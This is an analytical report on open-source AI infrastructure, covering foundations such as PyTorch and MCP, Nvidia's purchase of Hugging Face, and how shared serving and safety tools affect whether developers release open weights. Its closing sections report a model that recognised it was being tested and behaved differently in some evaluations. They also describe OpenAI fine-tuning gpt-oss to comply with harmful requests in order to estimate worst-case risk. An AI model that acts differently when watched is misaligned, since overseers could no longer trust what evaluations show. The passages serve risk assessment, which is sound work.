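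Model developers often work with projects such as vLLM before a launch. vLLM could run Kimi K3, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.8 on the day each came out, so hosts did not have to write their own software first.

Shared file formats make downloads safer and simpler. Older PyTorch files could contain commands that ran when someone opened them, so a stranger's model might carry a virus. A Safetensors file holds only the weights and a description of them. Hugging Face created the format and has given it to the PyTorch Foundation, according to It's FOSS's *PyTorch Foundation Expands Its Open Source AI Portfolio With Helion and Safetensors*.

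OpenMDW, a licence the Linux Foundation published in 2025, gives developers a common set of legal terms for AI models. Unlike most open-source licences, which were written for software, it covers weights, code, documentation and data together, and it puts no conditions on a model's outputs. A company that has approved it once can accept the next OpenMDW model without another long review. This helps only developers that are content with permissive terms. Moonshot, for example, could not use OpenMDW for Kimi without dropping the revenue-based condition in its licence.

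### Why Meta gave up PyTorch

Meta started PyTorch in 2016 and assigned hundreds of engineers to it. In September 2022 it moved the project to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) says the change would bring more diverse leadership and additional investment. Meta also had a practical reason for the move. Google and AMD would be more willing to pay for improvements to PyTorch if a competitor did not control it, and Meta would benefit from those improvements because it used PyTorch in its own research and products.

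The PyTorch Foundation's founding board had representatives from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Under its charter, as amended in February 2025, the foundation raises and spends money for PyTorch and related projects (PyTorch Foundation, 2025). The board guides the foundation alongside the Linux Foundation, and a technical council coordinates the projects. Maintainers, who hold their positions as individuals, decide which changes go into PyTorch itself.

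Meta therefore gave up less control than "transfer" suggests. It said at the time that the code and the way developers worked would stay the same. A company can pay for a board seat, but it needs to employ good engineers to have much influence over the code, and Meta already employed many.

Its rivals still gained a good deal. Huawei joined in 2023, helped start a working group on supporting more kinds of chip, and says its Ascend processors became the first additional platform in PyTorch. In September 2026 Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon joined at the highest membership level, which gives each a seat on the board and on the technical council. According to Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), more than 250 Chinese organisations contribute to the foundation's projects. Chinese chipmakers thus help run a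 foundation that Nvidia and AMD helped set up, even while the US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

The PyTorch Foundation's *Announcements* (2026) lists nine new members in October, including the cloud companies Nebius and Nscale and the shopping-software company Shopify at the highest membership level. The foundation now hosts six projects: PyTorch, vLLM, Ray, Safetensors, DeepSpeed (which makes large training runs more efficient) and Helion.

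Helion is an example of how sharing can help direct competitors. Engineers use it to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. They would normally write different kernels for Nvidia's chips and Google's, but the foundation says that a single Helion kernel beat specialised alternatives on both. Meta contributed the tool, and Google helped build the part that supports its own chips. Supporting both companies' chips makes it easier for customers to leave Nvidia.

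### Why Anthropic gave up MCP

MCP lets an AI application use outside tools, such as a calendar or a company database. The owner of the database runs a small program called an MCP server. On request, the server sends the application a list of the actions it can perform and the information each one needs. If the model calls for a database search, the application sends the request to the server and passes the result back to the model.

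Without a common standard, connecting ten AI applications to twenty tools might require 200 separate connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it takes only 30 pieces of software, one for each application and each tool.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. OpenAI and Google announced support the following spring, although both sell models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. This foundation is also part of the Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard way to leave instructions for coding agents, and Block contributed an agent called goose. Amazon, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft were the other founding members at the highest membership level.

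The board handles money, membership and the admission of new projects, while MCP's maintainers decide how the protocol works. The PyTorch Foundation divides responsibilities in the same way. OpenAI and Google gained some assurance that Anthropic could not change the standard to suit only Claude.

Anthropic's reason for sharing is stronger than Meta's was. Meta could have used a private PyTorch, though it would have had to pay for all the improvements. A private MCP would have been nearly useless, because few software companies would write a server that worked only with Claude. But a shared MCP lets the same server work with ChatGPT or an agent built on Kimi, so customers can switch more easily.

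### What developers keep for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their own serving systems, the systems that manage their largest training runs, the software that filters their training data, or most of the practice tasks they use in reinforcement learning. Google publishes JAX, its alternative to PyTorch, but JAX does not include Pathways, the system Google used to coordinate chips across data centres when it trained Gemini.

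Cost is much of the reason developers keep some serving software private. Suppose a developer's private software cuts its computing cost from $4 to $3 per million tokens. If the developer sells 500 trillion tokens a year, it saves $500 million a year. If it published the software, competitors could cut their own costs and lower their prices, so outside help with maintenance would have to be very valuable to make up for the lost advantage.

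Developers tend to share a tool when it works better with more users, as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does, or when everyone needs it and nobody wins customers by having it, as with a file format. They don't share tools that lower their own costs or contain lessons from expensive training runs. OpenAI, for example, publishes Triton, a language PyTorch uses for writing GPU kernels, but not the kernels and training code for its best models.

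A company may leave a useful tool unpublished even when it has no objection to sharing it, because preparing the code for outside users takes months. In 2025 DeepSeek considered publishing the engine that served its models, which it had built from an early version of vLLM. It decided against this because the code had become too different from vLLM and too closely tied to its internal systems, and it did not have enough people to maintain a public version. It offered to contribute separate improvements to existing projects instead.

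### Who employs the maintainers

Companies now employ most of the leading maintainers of the three serving engines, so a foundation can own a project's name without employing the people who understand its code.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started vLLM, and in January 2026 several of its creators founded a company around it, Inferact. Red Hat, IBM's open-source software company, employs other important contributors, many of whom joined when it bought the start-up Neural Magic. Leading SGLang developers also formed a company, RadixArk, that January. In February Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, joined Hugging Face with his team, on the understanding that they would keep control of the project's technical direction.

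These jobs let people work full-time on software they might otherwise have maintained in their spare time. But Inferact's investors will want income, and the easiest thing to sell might be a version of vLLM with improvements that the free one lacks. The PyTorch Foundation can keep the existing code open, but it can't require Inferact's engineers to add their best new ideas to it.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would also make it the employer of llama.cpp's main maintainers, if they stay. Llama.cpp is attractive partly because it runs on Apple, AMD and Intel hardware, so Nvidia would be paying for software that helps people run models without its chips.

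### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, and that more than 200,000 companies use it. Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* reports that about $11.9 billion will go to shareholders, and suggests that the purchase could help offset any slowdown in chip sales as Nvidia's largest customers invest in their own computing.

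SiliconANGLE reports that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm had invested in Hugging Face. They will therefore make money from the sale, but their main competitor will own a site that chip designers use to test their products and reach developers.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole industry and support models from every developer. He also said it would keep working with other companies' chips and clouds, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks these commitments, found most of them in Nvidia's filing with the US markets regulator. The promise not to require Nvidia hardware appears in the company's announcement but not in the filing.

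A statement in a filing matters to investors, but it gives AMD or a model developer no obvious way to force Nvidia to keep its word. The promises also looked briefly less secure in November, when Huang resigned. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded that his company would keep supporting open-source AI. Hugging Face's users had no say in Huang's resignation or in his return eleven days later, which dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang* (2026) reports.

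The US Justice Department has started asking about Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal for Hugging Face, according to two unnamed people cited by Reuters in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, carried by NDTV. They said officials had asked whether Nvidia would gain control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, how it might use the site to harm rivals, and who Hugging Face's competitors were. Stan (2026) covered the Reuters report on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

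The questions are part of a longer investigation into Nvidia. Officials have examined whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce AI chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. They have also examined its purchase in December 2025 of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too, so how it treats SchedMD's users may be the best early evidence of how it will treat Hugging Face's users.

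The Justice Department declined to comment. An inquiry does not mean Nvidia has broken the law or the government will sue. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) considers European approval the more uncertain hurdle. Regulators who are worried but do not want to block the deal could turn Nvidia's promises into binding conditions.

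### Stripe's agreement to buy OpenRouter

OpenRouter, whose usage data Nagle and Yue studied, is a much smaller platform than Hugging Face, but it is closer to where customers spend money. In May 2026 it said it served 8 million developers and offered more than 400 models, according to Bloomberg's *Stripe Clinches Over $7 Billion Deal to Buy AI Firm OpenRouter*.

The payments company Stripe confirmed on 19 August that it was buying OpenRouter, but did not disclose the price. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion. Investors had reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion only months earlier.

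Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's chief executive, says developers need "a neutral layer" to manage many models (The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter*). Stripe is a fairly plausible owner of such a layer because it does not depend on selling a language model or a chip. OpenRouter's earlier investors included CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company, so OpenRouter had conflicts of interest even before the deal.

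Neutrality matters particularly for open-weight models because several companies may host the same one, and OpenRouter can choose among them for the customer. A small change to its rules, such as weighting reliability more and price less, could move a lot of business from one host to another without the customer noticing. Stripe might have a reason to favour hosts that use its payment services.

Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that routing may become a commodity and that this is more or less the point of the deal. Stripe could accept a thin margin on routing if more AI spending passed through its payment system. The same reasoning leads a chipmaker to support free models.

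### How an owner could favour its own products

An owner can put rivals at a disadvantage without banning them. Suppose a company can rent an Nvidia chip for $4 an hour or a competitor's chip for $3. With equally well-tuned software, the Nvidia chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and the other produces 800, so a million tokens cost about $1.11 on the Nvidia chip and $1.04 on the competitor's. If Hugging Face's engineers spent a year improving only the Nvidia version and made it 30% faster, the Nvidia chip's cost per million tokens would fall to about $0.85. The competitor's chip would still be supported, as promised, but hardly anyone would have a reason to choose it.

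Nvidia could also make its own chips the default when someone rents computing through Hugging Face, place its own models higher in search results, or fix faults on its own hardware before those on other companies' hardware. It might learn about rivals' plans, because developers often upload a model privately before launch. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) asks whether the company will steer developers towards its products, but quotes an investor who thinks Nvidia will keep developers by staying neutral.

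Nvidia already has influence through the software beneath the shared tools. PyTorch is open, but on Nvidia chips it relies on CUDA, the company's own programming software. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that France's competition authority has expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA. Open tools do not remove that dependence unless someone also makes them support other chips well.

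Rivals can protect themselves by copying open code and developing it without the owner, which programmers call forking. When the database company Redis adopted a more restrictive licence in 2024, former contributors started a free copy called Valkey within days, with support from Amazon, Google and others. AMD or Amazon could pay for a fork of llama.cpp in the same way if Nvidia neglected their chips. However, a fork needs experienced maintainers, and the owner might already employ them.

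Foundation rules add some protection for the projects they cover. Nvidia will not be able to change the Safetensors format on its own, because Hugging Face gave the project to a foundation before the sale. But the Hugging Face site belongs to Hugging Face itself, and nobody can fork its user accounts, discussions or the many programs that download models from its address by default.

Developers can still publish the same weights elsewhere. Alibaba runs a rival site, ModelScope, which is popular in China, and the large cloud companies have their own catalogues. A developer who uploads each model to two sites loses little time and keeps an alternative ready. Switching would be harder for users, so Nvidia could probably give its own products a modest advantage before many people left.

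Inside the Suits proposes checking, a year after the deal closes, whether people can still upload, download and run models made for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms. Checking access alone would miss the kind of favouritism in the chip example, so independent engineers should also start measuring now how fast the same popular models run on several companies' chips using Hugging Face's software, and how long the site takes to fix faults on each chip. If Nvidia's lead grew after the purchase on Hugging Face's software but not on an independently maintained engine, that would be good evidence that the new owner was favouring its own hardware.

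## How shared tools change investment and release

Shared tools have two opposing effects on the release condition, G × g > M × s + R, regardless of who owns them. They help people adopt a model once its weights are public, which raises g, the multiplier on the profit that release brings elsewhere in the developer's business. They also help other companies sell access to the same model, which raises s, the share of its access margin that the developer loses.

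Shared tools affect s partly by letting rival hosts start sooner. Suppose a model will earn the same margin every month for six months, until a better one replaces it. If rival hosts need three months to write software that can run it, and then take 60% of the margin for the remaining three, the developer loses 30% of the total. If a shared serving engine can run the model on release day, the developer loses 60%.

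The effect on g depends on what the developer sells. Meta's small open model Muse Glimmer can run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card. LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports up to 236 tokens a second for one user on that card, much faster than anyone reads. Software that makes a free model this convenient gives people a reason to buy Nvidia's card, but Meta earns nothing directly from these users.

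### The three developers again

In the earlier example of an API seller, a chip maker and an entrant laboratory, g was 1 and s was 0.6. Suppose shared tools raise g to 1.5 and s to 0.8. The figures are again invented and in millions of dollars a year, and R is still zero.

| Developer | Result before | Gain elsewhere (G × g) | Margin lost (M × s) | Result with shared tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
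| API seller | −450 | 225 | 800 | −575 |
| Chip maker | +270 | 450 | 40 | +410 |
| Entrant laboratory | +20 | 300 | 240 | +60 |

The same tools give the API seller a stronger reason to stay closed and the chip maker a stronger reason to release. With these changes in g and s, tools make release more attractive to any developer whose ratio of G to M is above 0.4. That ratio is 0.15 for the API seller, 0.67 for the entrant and 6 for the chip maker.

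With s at 0.8, the entrant profits from release only if g is above 1.2. If tools raise g only to 1.1, release gains it 220 elsewhere but loses it 240 in margin, a net loss of 20, so it keeps its weights private. A revenue-gated licence could make release profitable by requiring large hosts to pay. If the licence cut s to 0.5 and g stayed at 1.1, the entrant would lose only 150 in margin and gain 70 overall. Some hosts might refuse to carry the model on those terms, which would reduce g, but release would still be profitable unless g fell below 0.75.

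So tools can sharpen the division between developers that rely on access fees and developers that sell something else, and a licence can offset the rise in s. We can't determine from this arithmetic whether tools lead to more releases overall, because that depends on how many real companies resemble the entrant and how much tools change g and s.

### Support on launch day

vLLM could run Kimi K3 from the day Moonshot published the weights, so rival hosts did not have to wait to offer it. The vLLM team and Inferact say in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that they had shown their integration work a week earlier.

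SGLang was ready that day too, although LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that the model's design breaks most of the assumptions that serving software makes. In K3, 69 layers keep a running summary of the text, which the software overwrites as it goes, and another 24 store data for every earlier token. SGLang has to manage both kinds of memory at once for a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

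Moonshot and Nvidia helped the SGLang team support Moonshot's model on launch day. Nvidia had an obvious reason to help. Moonshot was helping other companies sell its own product, but it had too few chips to serve everyone itself, and its licence, whose terms depended on revenue, made launch-day support much less of a threat. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026), Alibaba's model team and its cloud platform, Bailian, helped in the same way with Qwen 3.8, as did Nvidia and AMD.

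Meta arranged broader support for Muse Spark Open. Mint lists six compatible engines and libraries: SGLang, vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face Transformers, Apple's MLX and llama.cpp. Meta also added kernels written with its Helion tool to SGLang, and claims they run 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast on Nvidia and AMD chips. The gain for a whole reply is much smaller, at 3% on AMD's MI350 chip, because each kernel takes up only part of the total time. If a kernel takes 4% of that time, making it almost four times as fast saves about 3% of the total.

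Meta's Helion tool also helps Meta's competitors. PyTorch reports that engineers added Helion kernels to vLLM and ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models on two kinds of Nvidia chip. In several of the tests, vLLM handled more text with the Helion kernels. Meta can't easily improve shared serving software for Muse Spark without also improving it for Qwen.

Shared tools also support rivals' models, which is a reason to expect a modest g for any single developer. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* lists one release after another, up to a small ERNIE model on 5 November 2026. If every open-weight model runs well on its first day, good software support is no reason to choose Kimi over Qwen. It may still persuade customers to choose open-weight models over closed ones, but open-weight developers share those customers. Each developer still faces the full competition from rival hosts serving its own model.

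Meta seems to have chosen its licences with this exposure in mind. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the small model was available on launch day in several free tools and in Hugging Face's hosting service, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets hosts offer it without paying Meta. Many people can run a model of that size themselves, so Meta had little access income to protect. It put a revenue gate on the much larger Muse Spark Open, which most customers will have to rent. This fits the idea that a developer uses its licence to offset a high s, though two models from one company are weak evidence.

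Customers can also run open-weight models themselves instead of paying a host. Stripe does this with vLLM and cut the cost of running models by 73%, according to Mozilla's report as summarised in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). It handles 50 million calls a day on a third as many graphics chips. A model's developer would earn nothing from a customer like Stripe under a revenue-gated licence aimed at companies that resell access.

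### Why open models stall before production

Mozilla and SlashData's survey is the best evidence on how much room g has to rise. In May 2026 they questioned 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI features to applications. Among those using open models, 51% had them in production, where real users relied on them, compared with 63% for closed models. There was already a smaller gap at the pilot stage, with 60% for open models and 65% for closed, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*.

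The 12-point gap overstates how far open models trail closed ones. More developers use open models, perhaps partly because trying one costs so little. If 79% use open models and 51% of those reach production, about 40% of all surveyed developers run an open model in production. The same calculation gives about 45% for closed models, so the gap across the whole sample is about five points. Half the developers use both kinds, so many of them are probably counted in both figures.

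SlashData attributes the gap in production rates between closed and open models to a lack of tools and support, mainly because the gap widens with company size. Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the rate for open models rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData reasons that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would have overcome it for open models too.

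That is a reasonable argument that lack of money isn't the cause, but it doesn't show that tools are. Large companies may have harder work for a model, or may want a supplier they can sue. Mozilla itself lists four lasting advantages of closed models, according to @IT: accuracy over very long texts, software built around the model, ready-made compliance certificates, and a company that is answerable under a contract. Of these, better shared code could directly help only with the software.

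Mozilla compared the complaints of developers who gave up on open models with those of developers who stayed, and concluded that operational problems drove people away. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) likewise says that maintenance and integration showed the largest increases. But @IT reports that complaints about the model's performance differed most between the two groups, by 12 points, followed by integration at 11 and maintenance at 10. If @IT's figures are right, Mozilla's slogan that the gap is "tooling, not capability" is overstated. Only 17% of all users complained about performance, but those who left were much more likely to do so.

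Regional differences give the tools explanation some support. Mozilla found that developers used closed models more than open ones in only two regions, Western Europe and South America. Developers in those regions were also the most likely to complain that open models were difficult to deploy and host, at 27% and 30%. In Greater China and the rest of East Asia, where 89% of developers use open models, 19% and 11% complained of this. Easier deployment may have encouraged adoption, but developers who use open models a lot probably also get better at deploying them.

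As a rough estimate, if better tools raised the production rate for open models from 51% to 63%, deployments would increase by about 24%. If the developer's profit elsewhere grew in proportion, g would rise from 1 to about 1.24. With s at 0.8, the entrant laboratory would then gain $7 million a year from release, which is barely enough to matter. For g to reach the 1.5 in the earlier table, tools would also have to attract new users or increase spending by existing ones.

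Closing the gap could also raise s. Help Net Security reports that companies working with an outside vendor got open models into production more often than companies working alone. A hosting company can offer a bank the certificates, support and contract that downloaded weights lack. The bank would then pay the hosting company, and the developer would earn nothing from the bank unless it sold the same service itself or its licence gave it a share of the fees.

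### What sharing does to investment

Shared tools can change how much companies spend, and on what, even if no developer changes its release policy. The clearest saving comes from not writing the same software repeatedly. If 20 hosts want to offer a new model and supporting it takes one engineer ten months, doing the work separately would take 200 engineer-months, while adding support to one shared engine would take ten. The industry still repeats some of this work, since the vLLM and SGLang teams each added support for Kimi K3. A little repetition may be worthwhile, because competition between the engines gives both teams a reason to improve.

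Sharing also lowers the cost of starting a company, though more for hosts and application makers than for developers of new models. If a training run needs $500 million of computing and $20 million of software, free software makes it only about 4% cheaper. A company that adapts an existing model saves far more, because it also avoids most of the training. SGLang's companion tool Miles, for example, supported further reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 from the day the model's weights came out. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen alone. Publishing such a model is a form of entry, although many of these models may have hardly any users.

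Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) draws on Mozilla's report to suggest that European companies have a better opportunity in deployment, security and compliance software than in building another frontier model. This is sensible advice for a start-up with $20 million, but if every government followed it, Europe would still depend on American and Chinese companies for the models.

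Free-riding limits these savings. Every host benefits when someone fixes vLLM, so each would prefer another company to pay for the fix. Meta, Nvidia and AMD did pay for shared work on the launches above, but launch support quickly rewards the company whose model or chip it helps. Reviewing other people's code and keeping old features working help everyone a little, so this work is more likely to go unpaid.

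A Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, covering open-source software in general, shows how this second kind of work can accumulate. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that maintainers estimated 25% of the code changes they received were low-quality AI output. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was 31%, and 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Burnout had replaced code quality as their main worry.

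These figures show that a company can send a project a lot of code and still make its maintenance harder, though they don't measure free-riding. The company would help more by paying an experienced reviewer. The problem may ease. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes how AI-written security reports overwhelmed curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, in 2025. By April 2026, curl's lead developer was receiving more and more good reports, almost all written with AI's help.

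Another concern is how to fund new models. Mozilla says in the announcement of its report that open models account for about a third of usage but only 4% of revenue. These figures may come from different periods, because the 4% matches Nagle and Yue's figure for mid-2025, when open models' share of usage was smaller. Even so, low prices leave open-weight developers with little income from selling access to put into training. Better serving software would make this worse for a developer that depends on that income, but would matter much less to Nvidia.

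### Spending on what remains scarce

When everyone can use the same serving engine, a company can't win customers by having one. It has to spend on things competitors still lack, such as more computing power, better training data, or a better application. Anthropic's heavy spending on research computing fits this pattern, but the company would probably need that computing whether or not others shared their software.

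The evidence for applications is better. An AI agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory, runs its commands and limits what it may do. @IT describes how much the harness can affect scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed computer commands. In May 2026, an outside company's harness scored 79.8% with an Anthropic model, while Anthropic's own Claude Code scored 58.0% with the same model.

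Eight weeks later, the developers' own harnesses had moved ahead on a revised version of the test. OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 83.4% with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code scored 83.1% with Fable 5, while the best independent harness scored 80.4%. Both the test and some of the models had changed, so the improvement in Claude Code's score was not all due to its harness. The developers' lead is only about three points, so independent companies could plausibly regain it.

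Mozilla worries that customers will find it hard to leave a model developer. A developer can tune its harness to its own model, and the harness will then work less well with other models. When the testing company Vals AI ran several models in one neutral harness, their scores were fairly close. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.9% at $2.41 per task, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 67.8% at $0.43. A customer used to Claude Code may never make that comparison, because trying GLM properly would mean changing the software as well as the model.

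Xu and colleagues' theory helps explain why a closed developer would want this. In an extension of their model, customers can reuse what they have learned after switching to a competitor, which makes them harder for the original developer to keep. Shared harnesses and standards such as MCP make more of a customer's work reusable, so they should lower M, the margin from closed access, and make release less costly. But with g at 1.5 and s at 0.8, the API seller's margin would have to fall from $1 billion to about $280 million before release became more profitable. A developer that ties customers to its own application can keep the margin from falling that far.

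Meta went further with the first Muse Spark by keeping it almost entirely inside its own products, and Fortune considered it more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold. But tying a model to an application doesn't guarantee income. @IT reports that one Microsoft division cancelled most of its Claude Code licences by the end of June 2026, after per-token charges used up its annual AI budget within months. Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool. Both customers were presumably used to the software but still cut back when it cost too much.

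### Whether tools really affect release

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that shared tools have little effect on whether a company releases its weights, because the company decides mainly on the basis of training costs and what its rivals are doing.

Meta's record supports the sceptic. ETV Bharat reports that Meta released Muse Spark Open but kept the Wonder models closed in the same week. Meta had PyTorch, Helion and the same serving engines available for both, so tools can't explain why it treated them differently. The models' value to Meta can explain it, since the Wonder models were stronger. Rivalry also explains some of Meta's behaviour better than tools do. *Meta Sparks A Price War* lists output prices of $25 to $50 per million tokens for three leading closed models in the summer of 2026, which left Meta plenty of room to undercut them.

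But shared tools could still be part of the reason companies considered release at all. Few companies would have bothered to use a 2.8-trillion-weight model if each had needed to write its own engine for it, so Moonshot would have gained much less attention by publishing one. Tools that are available for every release can make all releases more attractive without explaining why a company releases one model and not another. Meta's choices in October are therefore evidence against the idea that tools determine which models are released, but they provide little evidence about whether there would be fewer releases without the tools.

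The survey, the launch announcements and Xu and colleagues' equations provide no causal evidence that a shared tool led a developer to release or withhold a model. To get such evidence, researchers would need a case where a tool improved for some developers and not for others, for reasons unrelated to the developers' plans.

The work on Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 may have created a natural experiment. Both models combine layers that keep a running summary with layers that store every token, and inference engines needed new code to run them. A small laboratory already training a model of this kind could benefit from that code without having asked for it. A laboratory using an older design would gain little because its design was already well supported. Researchers could pair laboratories from the two groups with similar training costs and similar distances behind their closest rivals, then compare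 what they released before and after August 2026.

If shared tools affect developers' behaviour, laboratories with the newer design should change more than the others. They might publish weights more often, or add a revenue gate because hosts could now copy their service immediately. If behaviour depends on training cost and rivalry instead, both groups should act much the same. There may be too few laboratories to tell, and those that chose the newer design might differ in other ways, such as having more ambitious engineers.

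An experiment could at least measure g and s. SGLang's maintainers could take a dozen small models about to be released and provide the fastest kernels for a random half at launch and for the other half a month later. The developers would need to disclose their income from access and from other sources during that month. Training costs and rivals would be similar in the two halves on average, so any clear difference in income would come from the software. Large developers would probably refuse to take part because they help write the code so that it is ready on launch day.

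## Whether shared safety tools would change release decisions

Shared safety tools could affect release decisions by lowering R, the developer's yearly cost from misuse, liability and lost secrets. With R at $30 million, the hypothetical entrant laboratory would lose $10 million a year by releasing its weights. If free safety tools cut R to $15 million, it would gain $5 million a year instead. The API seller would lose $450 million a year by releasing its weights even if R were zero, so no safety tool would change its decision.

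A developer that doesn't expect to pay for misuse will probably release its model anyway, but cheaper safety tools might make it more careful. For example, if testing a model costs $5 million and saves the developer $2 million in losses, the developer will skip the tests, but it will run them if a shared version costs $1 million.

Tests can also discourage release. A developer that finds its model is better at hacking than expected will raise its estimate of R and may keep the weights private.

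### Four kinds of safety work

| Safety work | When it helps | What happens once people download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests, such as Inspect | Before release | Others can repeat the tests, but testing does not change the model |
| Open classifiers, such as gpt-oss-safeguard | While a company hosts the model | Anyone running a private copy can leave them out |
| Filtering of training data | During training | The gap in the model's knowledge remains unless someone fills it |
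| Shared threat reports | After someone detects misuse | Defenders get a warning, but nobody can block the copy |

The UK's AI Security Institute published Inspect, its free software for testing AI models, in 2024. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and a rule for scoring the results. Inspect can run the same test on open and closed models and keeps a record of each attempt. This makes scores easier to compare than the ExploitBench results that Z.ai and Anthropic each reported for GLM-5.3.

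If testers publish their questions as well as their software, models may recognise the questions. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that the closed Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined before. Meta found signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, mainly external ones with public materials. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch. Testers can share software and still keep their questions private, as CAISI does with PortBench.

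A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or replies against a set of rules. OpenAI released one called gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, working with ROOST, a non-profit that provides free online-safety software. Many classifiers learn one set of rules from labelled examples, but gpt-oss-safeguard reads the host's written policy along with each message, so the host can change the policy without retraining the model. It needs more computing power than a small classifier.

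When dangerous requests are rare, even a good classifier flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose a host receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Sharing the classifier saves each host the cost of building one, but the host still has to run it and deal with customers annoyed by the false alarms.

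Threat reports describe how people have misused a model, so that other companies can look for the same behaviour. OpenAI has published such reports since 2024. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A closed developer can use these reports to find and ban accounts, while an open-weight developer can use them to decide what to test next. However, an open-weight developer sees little misuse itself unless it also hosts its models.

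### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models used to estimate the danger of a release mainly by counting how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can change. Their team at OpenAI therefore made versions of gpt-oss-120b that would comply with harmful requests and be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

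The two kinds of test can give very different results. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above 20%, OpenAI's baseline for human experts.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not do this in biology or hacking. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

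The altered model beat OpenAI's closed o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more, on which the model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It never beat o3 at hacking, and neither model could complete any of the five simulated networks without hints.

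Wallace and colleagues altered only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Alibaba's models, and therefore overestimated the added risk from gpt-oss. But they had fairly little specialist training data and used simple agent software, so a determined attacker might have achieved more with gpt-oss than they did.

OpenAI's researchers say the results contributed to the decision to release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI relied on its own framework and had no external oversight. Outside groups, including SecureBio and METR, commented on the research, but none could stop the release. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks and presented no comparable tests. Cheaper shared tests might have helped in those cases, since few companies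 want to spend millions attacking their own models.

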